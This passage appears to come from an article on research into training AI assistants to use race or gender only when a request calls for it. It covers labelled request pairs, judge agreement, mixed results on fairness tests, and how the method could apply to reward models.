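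The second experiment comes closer to testing selectivity. Demir and colleagues trained on invariant pairs, dependent pairs and requests that mention no race or gender, and applied the matching objective only to the invariant pairs. LLM judges rated the answers to dependent requests about as highly as before training, whereas ratings fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. When a request called for using race or gender, the assistant did so as much as the ordinarily trained one. This is better evidence of judgment than anything in the sycophancy experiments, but the results are mixed. On multiple-choice questions that require treating groups differently, the assistant trained with the transformed version got fewer right than the ordinarily trained one. On a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups ended just as large.

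### Who decides which details matter

Selective training depends on the labels, which a language model assigned in this dataset. Kimi K2.5 wrote the paired requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked each pair and labeled it under the researchers' written policy. The LLM judges that rated the answers agreed only moderately. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

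Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels contain contestable judgments about when race or gender should change an answer. In doubtful cases, their policy treats positively framed requests as invariant, requires a dependent label to name the specific content that should differ, and labels cases that remain unclear as agnostic. The researchers left the agnostic pairs out of the mixed training but used them for testing. On these pairs, the selectively trained assistants outscored the ordinarily trained one by both the invariant and the dependent standards. The researchers plan to release the pairs but not their grading criteria, to avoid presenting their judgments as the truth.

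A developer could train a reward model in the same way, applying the margin penalty to invariant pairs, the ordinary preference loss to dependent pairs, and neither to contested pairs, such as those about whether a user's age matters for holiday advice. Leaving those pairs out would not make the reward model neutral on them, because the ordinary preference data would still affect its margins.
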